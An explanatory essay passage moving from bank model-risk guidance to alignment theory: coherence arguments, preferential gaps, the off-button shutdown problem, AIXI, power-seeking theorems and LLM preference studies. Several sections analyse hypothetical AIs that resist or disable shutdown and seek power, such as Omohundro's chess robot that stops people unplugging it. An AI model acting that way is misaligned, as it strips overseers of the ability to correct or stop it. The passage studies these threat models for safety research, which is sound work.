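The regulators were also wary of safety margins. A bank might think it is being cautious when it prepares for an extreme outcome from its model, such as the worst 1 percent of cases, but if the model has the wrong distribution, that outcome may not be unusual in reality. OFHEO's test included such a margin, an extra 30 percent of capital to cover management and operating risks, but it did not protect against defaults at four or five times the predicted rate. Robust control improves on a fixed margin because it looks for the errors that would most harm a particular decision, but it also starts from the model's own probabilities.

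On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also says supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling.

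The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the warning about models with common assumptions, but drops the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year. Checkers still need "sufficient independence", but the regulators now judge a check by its rigor rather than by where the checkers sit in the organization. The shift is not entirely new, because the regulators had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself. The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, and the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these technologies.

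Lighter oversight may be sensible for a small bank with a few simple models. It is harder to judge whether it suits large banks, because nobody seems to have measured whether effective challenge works. The agencies had 15 years of experience, but the documents announcing the change include no figures on whether banks that checked their models well lost less money than those that didn't. Such figures would be hard to produce, because nobody sees the losses that a successful check prevents. The case for independent checking therefore rests mostly on examples of what happens without it, and OFHEO's is one of the clearest.

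## Must a capable AI behave like an expected-utility maximizer?

Economists who model households as expected-utility maximizers mostly accept that the assumption is false. Some alignment theorists, however, argue that a sufficiently capable AI system will behave like a maximizer whatever its builders intended, because every other way of choosing wastes resources. If they are right, the maximizer is a fairly accurate model of advanced AI, and conclusions about maximizers, several of which are alarming, apply to it.

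### The argument from avoidable losses

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody counteracts them. One is to express their goals as a utility function and try to maximize it. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that this is because an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can lose resources without getting anything it values in return.

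*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free, and then the onion with mushroom, and the person accepts both times. The person now has the original slice and one penny less, and after a thousand rounds would be $10 poorer.

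Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. The person followed a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another strategy (keeping the mushroom slice) would have been better in some way they care about and worse in none. A coherence argument is an argument that any agent who isn't an expected-utility maximizer will accept avoidable losses of this kind.

Money pumps can also involve probabilities. Yudkowsky adapts an example known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. But most people also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of u, then the choices imply

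First choice: 1 > 0.9u

Second choice: 0.45u > 0.5, so 0.9u > 1

Someone can profit from this by offering a game with a coin toss and a switch. If the coin lands tails, the player gets nothing. If it lands heads, the player gets either a certain $1 million or a 90 percent chance of $5 million, depending on the switch, which starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, prefers the second, and pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin then lands heads, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

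These losses are tiny, but Omohundro thought the possibility of them would shape advanced AI. Competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that can rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses in advance and remove the ones that are easy enough to fix. It would then have a clear goal, and reasons to protect that goal, gather resources and keep running. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, which will try to stop anyone from unplugging it because it can't win games without power. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls this way of making predictions about advanced AI surprisingly simple.

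The argument that a capable AI will be pushed toward maximizing expected utility resembles Muth's case for rational expectations, in which an insider could profit from firms' forecasting errors, and it has a similar limit. The pressure should be strong against mistakes that a system makes every day and that harm it each time, but much weaker on rare choices, such as whether to let somebody switch the system off.

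### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Omohundro based the argument on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
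- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and the same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if its ranking of lotteries matches their ranking by expected utility for some utility function. The pizza eater violates transitivity, and the player who moves the switch violates independence.

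The theorem contains nothing about losing money, and it doesn't establish that capable agents satisfy the axioms or that an agent which satisfies them ever calculates a utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems* that alignment writers had cited this theorem and several others as showing that any agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, though none of the theorems proves this.

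Some of the other theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, also derive a utility function from axioms about preferences and don't mention losses. *Dutch book* arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility. However, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, two properties that a coherence argument is supposed to establish.

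Yudkowsky had named Wald's theorem as the real argument and said in a footnote that the examples in the essay were intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. Several commenters complained that Thornley's title was misleading, since all these theorems have something to do with coherence. That objection is about wording and doesn't refute Thornley's claim about what the theorems prove.

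Even if the missing theorem were proved, the argument would still have a gap. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, accepts that non-maximizers are exploitable but points out that this doesn't directly imply that an AI will become a maximizer. Real agents can only be approximately rational. Yudkowsky agrees that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a powerful AI's remaining lapses may be too subtle for humans to notice, in which case it will look coherent to us.

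### Does every behaviour maximize something?

Rohin Shah raised a different objection to the argument in 2018, which Grace (2021) reconstructs and then answers in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Suppose a creature lies on the ground and twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else, it maximizes expected utility perfectly. So if all we know about an AI is that it maximizes expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do, including whether it will resist being switched off.

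We can defend the pizza eater the same way, since they may enjoy swapping slices. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris. To call a series of trades a loss, we have to assume something about what the agent wants, for example that it wants money and doesn't care about the trades themselves. Such assumptions are usually reasonable, but they aren't part of the theorem.

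Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. A system's choices come from its internal parts, and conflict between those parts can be wasteful even when an observer could invent a utility function that fits the choices. In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a membership with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than $5 would have bought. The program may prefer that sequence of deals, but if it is trying to get a good membership and save money, and weighs those aims differently from one deal to the next, then its makers and users have a reason to fix it, as does the program itself if it can change itself.

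Grace expects most such repairs to leave a system pursuing roughly what it pursued before, with less waste. An agent that can't decide whether a red ball is worth 10 blue balls or 15 is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. A system that wastes less also pursues its goals harder, so on average the pressure favours the goal-directed behaviour that worried Omohundro.

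This answers Shah well, but it replaces a claim about logic with a claim about the strength of a pressure, which Grace admits nobody knows. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. Grace adds that the arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences could have a similar effect.

### Preferences with gaps

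Thornley's most original objection concerns completeness. An agent that has to choose between two options may still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference between them without being indifferent. A person who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, and will prefer one if an extra dollar is added to it. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*.

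An agent with such a gap can't be an expected-utility maximizer. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, yet the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

Call the egg A, the egg plus a dollar A+, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A and ranks neither against B. It seems open to a money pump, a version of which the philosopher Ruth Chang described in 1997:

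1. The agent has A+, and someone offers B for it. The agent doesn't prefer A+, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers A for B. The agent doesn't prefer B, so it may accept again.

The agent could have kept A+ and now has A. But its preferences didn't require it to make either trade, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, which is that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent refuses A and keeps the album. It doesn't prefer A to the album, so refusing leaves it no worse off by its own standards.

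Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can think ahead. Such an agent gives up A+ only if something available later is no worse than A+. Anything it likes better than that later option is also no worse than A+, so the rule never stops it from taking something it prefers.

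After a commenter raised a problem case, Thornley limited the rule to situations where the agent has learned nothing new since it turned an option down. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose an agent turns down $50 for a coin flip that pays $200 or $1, and gets the $1. Someone then offers it $49 in exchange. If the original rule is taken literally, the agent would have to refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down.

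The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, has a deeper objection. Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on options that are no longer available. At the second step A+ is gone, so choosing A over B can't be irrational, and the fault must lie in the agent's preferences. Thornley replies that, whether or not this is a good ideal for rational people, alignment researchers need to know what AI systems will actually do. An AI can easily keep track of what it has turned down, and doing so protects it from the pump. Thornley's argument is stronger, and it also weakens the Allais pump, because a player who picks a setting for the switch and sticks to it never pays to go back.

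Other critics replied that an agent with such a memory will behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen A over B, for example, it has to act as if it preferred A to a slightly worse version of B, even if it originally ranked neither above the other. Thornley accepts that the agent must act as if it had ranked everything once it has made a wide enough variety of decisions, but says that it could take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

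Oliver Habryka asked for a concrete case in which a powerful and useful system would sensibly have incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested three: a system for which comparing everything would take too many resources, one that copies the gaps in human values, and one that does nothing when it recognises an unfamiliar situation. All three are plausible, and a cautious engineer might build the last one on purpose.

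### Would the agent fill the gaps itself?

Even if nobody can exploit an agent with gaps, it might have something to gain by closing them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would. (John Wentworth had argued in 2019 that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, and then changed his mind.) Their example is two friends who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both agree:

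| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Treated as a single agent, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. It won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David does. So it may get stuck with mushroom when it could have reached pepperoni by trading for anchovy first.

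Before any offers arrive, the friends can sign a contract. With some probability John gives up the right to block mushroom-for-anchovy trades, and with some other probability David gives up the right to block anchovy-for-pepperoni trades. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as they would without the contract. As an invented example, suppose they would finish with mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 40 percent without the contract, and 20, 30 and 50 percent with it. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to change itself until it has a complete ranking.

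They also list weaknesses in the argument. Oddly, the friends ignore future offers when they consider a trade but think carefully about the future when they sign the contract. The friends also need to have the same beliefs about which offers are coming, or they may not find a contract that both want.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, rejects their conclusion and presents theorems to show that agents with gaps in their preferences need not choose dominated strategies. The pizza example suggests how. The friends lose out because they consider each trade in isolation. If they knew which offers were coming, they could plan to go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, without ever deciding how good anchovy is. But a critic of Petersen's proposal objected that an agent that commits at the start to a plan for everything it might meet has in effect already completed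 its preferences.

The pair of friends is also a very small market. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists with the argument that if a market has no representative agent, somebody should be able to earn money by arranging the contracts that would create one. They say most economists think real markets have no representative agent. People in those markets have long looked for such profits, which suggests that the pressure towards complete preferences is often too weak to produce them, perhaps because contracts are expensive to write and enforce. An AI that can edit its own preferences might complete them more easily.

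### The shutdown problem

This dispute matters because designers want an AI that works hard and lets people switch it off. For a maximizer, those aims conflict. Suppose an AI will finish 4 tasks if someone presses its off button at noon and 10 if nobody does (the numbers are again invented). If its utility is the number of tasks it finishes, it would give up as many as 5 of those 10 to disable the button.

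A designer could try to make the AI indifferent between shutting down at noon and running all day by adding a bonus of 6 for the shutdown. But a change in the number of tasks the AI expects to finish in a full day would end that indifference. If the number rose to 11, the AI would again have a reason to disable the button, and if it fell to 9, the AI would have a reason to get somebody to press it.

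A preferential gap is more robust than indifference. The designer gives the AI a preference for more tasks over fewer when the shutdown time is the same, and no preference between a noon shutdown and running all day. The AI still prefers 10 tasks to 9, so it is useful, but an extra task in the afternoon no longer gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley's proposal to solve the shutdown problem with incomplete preferences led Wentworth and Lorell to write up their argument against such preferences.

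A gap in the AI's preferences removes its reason to disable the button but doesn't give it a reason to leave the button alone. An AI that chooses arbitrarily between unranked options might still disable it. One remedy is a rule from Wentworth's earlier work, under which an agent gives up what it has only for something it strictly prefers. An AI that follows this rule and starts with a working button leaves it alone. But the AI also misses some gains. If it has A, and someone will offer B for A and then A+ for B, it refuses B and never gets the extra dollar.

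The AI also can't be sure whether anyone will press the button, so it has to choose between gambles. Philosophers disagree about how an agent with gaps in its preferences should do that. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Wherever the egg is, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so it seems free to take the right-hand one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it must take the left-hand one, because that box offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar.

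Their principle would suit an AI with an off button. If the chance of a shutdown is fixed, the AI has to choose the act that gets more done whether or not it is shut down. But the principle alone gives the AI no reason to change that chance, because it doesn't rank running all day against being shut down at noon.

None of this helps if the AI completes its preferences. A complete ranking must put running all day above, below or equal to a noon shutdown, so the designer faces the original problem again. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the training process could complete the preferences even if the agent doesn't decide to. Researchers can partly test whether training produces complete and consistent preferences.

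### Measurements on language models

The best-known test is by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models answered more consistently, and cycles like the pizza eater's fell to fewer than 1 percent of cases in the largest models. This is what one would expect from Omohundro's argument, although nobody was exploiting these models. A simpler explanation is that more capable models are better at imitating consistent writing.

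The test is less informative about gaps. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, so that

P(X chosen over Y) = Φ( (μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A+ has an average of 1 and A an average of 0, both with a spread of 0.3, while B has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 5. The formula then implies that a model picks A+ over A 99 percent of the time, A+ over B 54 percent of the time, and A over B 46 percent of the time. That is almost exactly how an agent with Thornley's gap would answer if it chose at random between unranked options. So a good fit doesn't show that preferences are complete. Researchers would have to look specifically at whether small improvements break ties.

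Other researchers doubt that the answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that leading models' expressed preferences varied greatly with how a question was presented. Researchers often average over different presentations to correct for this, but averaging can hide the problem. For example, a model that always picks the first option listed will seem indifferent once researchers average its answers over both orders.

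A consistent agent can still be bad at getting what it wants. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to separate having the wrong values from failing to act on the right ones. Their measure, *rational value risk*, is

risk = average utility of ideal answers − average utility of the model's answers

on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. They usually sampled 64 answers to each question. For mathematics and programming, a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For conversation, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, supplied the supposedly ideal answers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as judge. Some of the results are:

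| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.220 | 0.094 | 0.139 | 0.042 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.530 | 0.102 | 0.342 | 0.062 |
| Recent competitions (MathArena) | 0.997 | 0.913 | 0.992 | 0.885 |
| Conversation (UltraFeedback) | 0.221 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.122 |

The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.431 on the competition problems. Training on human preferences helped a lot on easier tasks. Training Tülu-3-8B on comparisons between better and worse answers cut its risk on school mathematics from 0.412 to 0.142 but hardly changed its risk on competition problems.

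Calling all of this irrationality is questionable. On the mathematical tasks, the measure is 1 minus the model's accuracy, so a model that cannot solve a competition problem counts as almost completely irrational, although a student who fails the same problem is usually just not good enough at mathematics. The conversation scores depend heavily on the judge. When Qwen2.5-72B judged answers on a second set of conversations, AlpacaEval, its risk was −0.002, meaning it rated its own answers slightly higher than the ideal ones.

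An experiment with voting is better evidence that irrationality is a separate problem. Qian and He had models answer the same question several times and took the most common answer. On the harder mathematics, going from 2 votes to 32 cut Llama-3.1-8B's risk from 0.451 to 0.212, with no change to the model. So on many questions the model could find the right answer but often gave a different one. Longer reasoning also helped, but with diminishing returns. Tülu-3-8B's risk on school mathematics fell from 0.858 with no reasoning to 0.152 with 256 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, but only to 0.123 with 2,048.

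Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply a similar measure to agents that learn by trial and error. The loss from an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. They divide the difference between the loss in training and the loss in deployment into a part caused by changes in the environment and a part caused by how well the algorithm generalizes. In two simple games, about driving a taxi and walking beside a cliff, changes in the environment made agents' choices worse, while varying the environment during training improved them. An agent that chooses almost perfectly in its training environment can therefore choose much worse in others, so even strong pressure towards coherence in training may not produce an agent that is coherent in deployment.

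## What do theorems about unbounded and optimal agents say about trained systems?

Some theorists study agents that choose perfectly by definition, leaving aside how coherent *trained systems* (AI models produced by machine learning) will become. An *unbounded agent* has unlimited computing power and memory. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible expected reward in a given environment. Nobody can build an unbounded agent, and training rarely produces an optimal policy outside simple games, so applying a conclusion about either to a trained system requires a further argument.

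### AIXI

The best-known unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a reward r. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define its planning rule and its beliefs separately, and together they give

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × W

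W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p with U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

The brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what each one ranges over.

The second line represents AIXI's beliefs. Each p is a computer program that might be generating the agent's world, U is the computer that runs it, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The sum includes only programs that would produce exactly these percepts in response to these actions, so AIXI learns by dropping programs that get a percept wrong. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

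The first line is AIXI's plan, and the square bracket is the total reward from now until the last step, m. AIXI averages this total over everything it might perceive, using the weights W, and assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step. A chess player looks ahead in a similar way, but AIXI follows every possible future to the last step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one step remains and only two programs fit the history. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the 13-bit program, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 10. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.9, for pressing left and 1/9 × 10, or about 1.1, for pressing right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though that earns nothing under the shorter program.

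Almost the only thing a designer can adjust in the formula is U, which is in effect the programming language that determines which worlds count as simple. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that some choices of U make the agent's starting beliefs "dogmatic". Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with such a choice of U, AIXI can start out so sure that leaving some routine means permanent ruin that it never tries anything else, and so never finds out it was wrong.

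### What AIXI leaves out

Nobody can run AIXI, even on an enormous computer. Calculating W requires knowing which programs eventually produce a given output, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

AIXI is also not part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to rewrite their brain. In the formula, AIXI chooses the best action at every step up to m, whatever happens, so it cannot represent an event that destroys or alters the computer it runs on, such as an anvil falling on it. People can unplug, copy or retrain a real AI system.

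Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made this the subject of *Embedded Agency* (2019). They describe four problems for an agent that is a part of its environment:

- It has to compare the results of different actions, although it is itself a physical process that will take only one of them.
- It has to model a world that is bigger than its own memory and that contains the agent.
- It may build a successor or change itself, and needs the result to keep its aims even if the result is smarter than it is.
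- It is made of parts, and those parts may start working towards something else.

None of these problems arises for AIXI, which is one reason it is so much easier to write down than a real agent.

### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

In an essay on the methodology of unbounded analysis, Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the approach with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a famous chess-playing automaton had a person hidden inside. His reason was that chess, unlike arithmetic, has no fixed sequence of steps for a machine to follow. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, by following every line of play to the end. No such computer could exist, and a machine did not beat the world champion until 1997. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the machine had to compute. Yudkowsky argues that if we can't say how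 to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are confused about the problem rather than short of computing power.

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is Yudkowsky's dialogue about the same idea. It is set in a world where people build rockets but have never worked out the laws of motion. A researcher studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. A visitor objects that real rockets face wind and don't look like cannonballs. The researcher replies that nobody yet knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon even without wind, and that a better engine will not fix this.

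This is a good defence of the research, because a failure in the unbounded case shows that a concept is missing. But a success there may be useless in practice, as Shannon's method was until people found ways to search far less. People also sometimes build things that work before they have the concepts. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before anyone understood thermodynamics, and language models now follow most instructions fairly well, although nobody can define what it is to follow an instruction as intended. Yudkowsky would answer that working most of the time is acceptable for a pump but may not be for a superintelligence, which is a fair reply if failure really would be irreversible.

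The defence also doesn't justify predicting that a trained system will do whatever the unbounded agent does, just as the rocket researcher never claimed that real rockets would circle the Earth forever.

### Putting the agent back into the world

AIXI cannot fix this by including itself in its possible worlds, because its list contains only worlds that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies this to a world with two AIXI agents. Each agent's environment contains the other agent, so the true environment is missing from its list and its model is misspecified. No amount of evidence can correct this, because AIXI never gives any weight to a world outside its list.

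Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way around this in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program will do, even if the program consults the device, and they avoid paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. An AIXI with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain copies of itself. As with Muth's farmers, its forecasts have to be consistent with the behaviour they cause. This version is easier to approximate than the original, because there is an algorithm whose answers get closer to the oracle's the longer it runs, but it still needs unlimited computing. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, though they say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

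Other versions relax different assumptions. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own future behaviour and plans only one step ahead. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, treating the agent as just some of the bits in the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this approach captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory.

Wyeth and Hutter's own paper tests the simplest idea, which people had generally assumed, without proof, would fail. *Joint AIXI* predicts its own actions the way it predicts everything else, as output of the universe's program. They put it in a very simple world, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Yet for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action. Some of the programs it considers stop producing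 output, so its probabilities add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it does eventually learn any world that contains no chance.

An adversary has to choose the actions to cause this failure, and an agent that chooses its own may never produce such a sequence, so the failure is less damning than it sounds. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would behave sensibly in practice. Twenty-five years after AIXI was introduced, theorists are still working out whether an agent that regards itself as part of the world can learn a trivial game. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that some of the difficulty is conceptual, but it doesn't help predict what a particular language model will do.

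### Why optimal policies tend to keep their options open

AIXI maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, so we can't tell from its formula alone whether it would, for example, let people switch it off. Alexander Turner and colleagues approached that question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by considering many reward functions at once. They treat *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure the power of a situation as, roughly, the reward an optimal policy could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

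In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to a single final outcome, A, and the second lets the agent choose among three others, B, C and D. Reward depends only on the final outcome, and the rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward. An optimal policy picks the second door whenever B, C or D has the highest reward, which is true for three quarters of reward functions.

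We don't need to know the distribution, because any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the highest reward is behind the second door. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can also calculate the power of each position. On average, the single outcome is worth 0.5 and the best of the three is worth 0.75.

Now let A be "someone switches the agent off". If 999 other outcomes are available to an agent that keeps running, staying on is optimal for 99.9 percent of reward functions, even if nobody gives the agent a wish to survive. Turner and colleagues proved versions of this for much more complex environments, as long as the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other and the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.

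The proof is correct, so any disagreement must be about whether its assumptions fit trained systems. The most doubtful assumption is that each outcome's reward is drawn independently. Suppose B, C and D differ only in ways that the reward ignores, such as the colour of the room where the agent ends up. They then share one reward, which is higher than A's only half the time, and the preference for the second door disappears. Designers also do not pick reward functions at random, and they can reward an agent for letting people switch it off.

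### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner became a sharp critic of how people used the result. *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, his 2022 essay, argues that training uses reward to change a system, and that the finished system need not want reward or compute how to get it, just as a dog trained with biscuits may keep sitting on command when there are none. Turner later wrote that he had daydreamed about retracting the 2021 paper because it might be misleading people into using optimal policies to predict what training would produce.

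However, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also showed in 2022 that the counting argument does not depend on optimality, the assumption that people usually attack first. The argument applies to any decision-maker that is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its goal setting easily changes which outcome it brings about. Even an agent that chooses badly will end up behind the second door under most settings, as long as it steers towards whatever it was set to pursue. The argument still depends on an assumption about how the goal gets chosen.

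Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár address that assumption in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They suppose that training gives a system a goal consistent with all the rewards it received. Many goals meet this condition, because the rewards don't cover situations that never came up in training. They prove that a system that has learned one of these goals more or less at random is likely to avoid being shut down when it meets a new situation in which it can.

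In the two-door example, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on what training covered. The numbers here are invented, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. If training involved none of the four outcomes, all four rewards could still take any value in that range, and the chance that the agent avoids A is 75 percent. If training has fixed the reward for shutdown at 0.9, the agent avoids it only if one of the other three outcomes has a higher reward, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With 30 other outcomes instead of three, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. Training an agent to accept shutdown therefore helps a lot when it has few alternatives and much less when it has many.

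Anyone who trains these systems would naturally give those percentages little weight, even as a rough guide. Training may not give a model a single goal, and the goals it does instil are surely not chosen at random from all those that fit. Training could favour simple goals, or ones that resemble the human goals in the text the model learned from. Krakovna and Kramár present their assumptions as simplifications, and nobody has measured how far off those assumptions are.

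Even perfect competence in training would not make a system predictable in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) suppose that an AI knows exactly what each of its actions does in its training environment and always picks the action it believes is best. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 succeeds for 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 percent, and blood pressure also plays a part. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit the training data equally well, so someone who has only watched the AI in training cannot tell which set it holds. Under the first, the AI expects treatment 1 to succeed for 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent,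 so it prescribes treatment 1. Under the second, it expects treatment 1 to succeed for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent, so it prescribes treatment 0.

Under certain conditions, an observer can still rule out some actions, mostly when the system's new circumstances were already common in training. Unfortunately for safety, a real opportunity to escape human control would be rare in training, if it came up at all.

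### Are AI systems' failures systematic or erratic?

An optimal agent with the wrong goal fails the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do. They asked models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that answers 14 every time has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. One that answers 6, 10 and 14 equally often has no bias and a variance of about 10.7. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

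They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. The fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain this, because among a model's answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were more erratic than those with less, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more consistent or slightly less so, and that trend was noisy.

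In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. With increasing model size, the models improved faster at identifying the minimum than at moving toward it consistently. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

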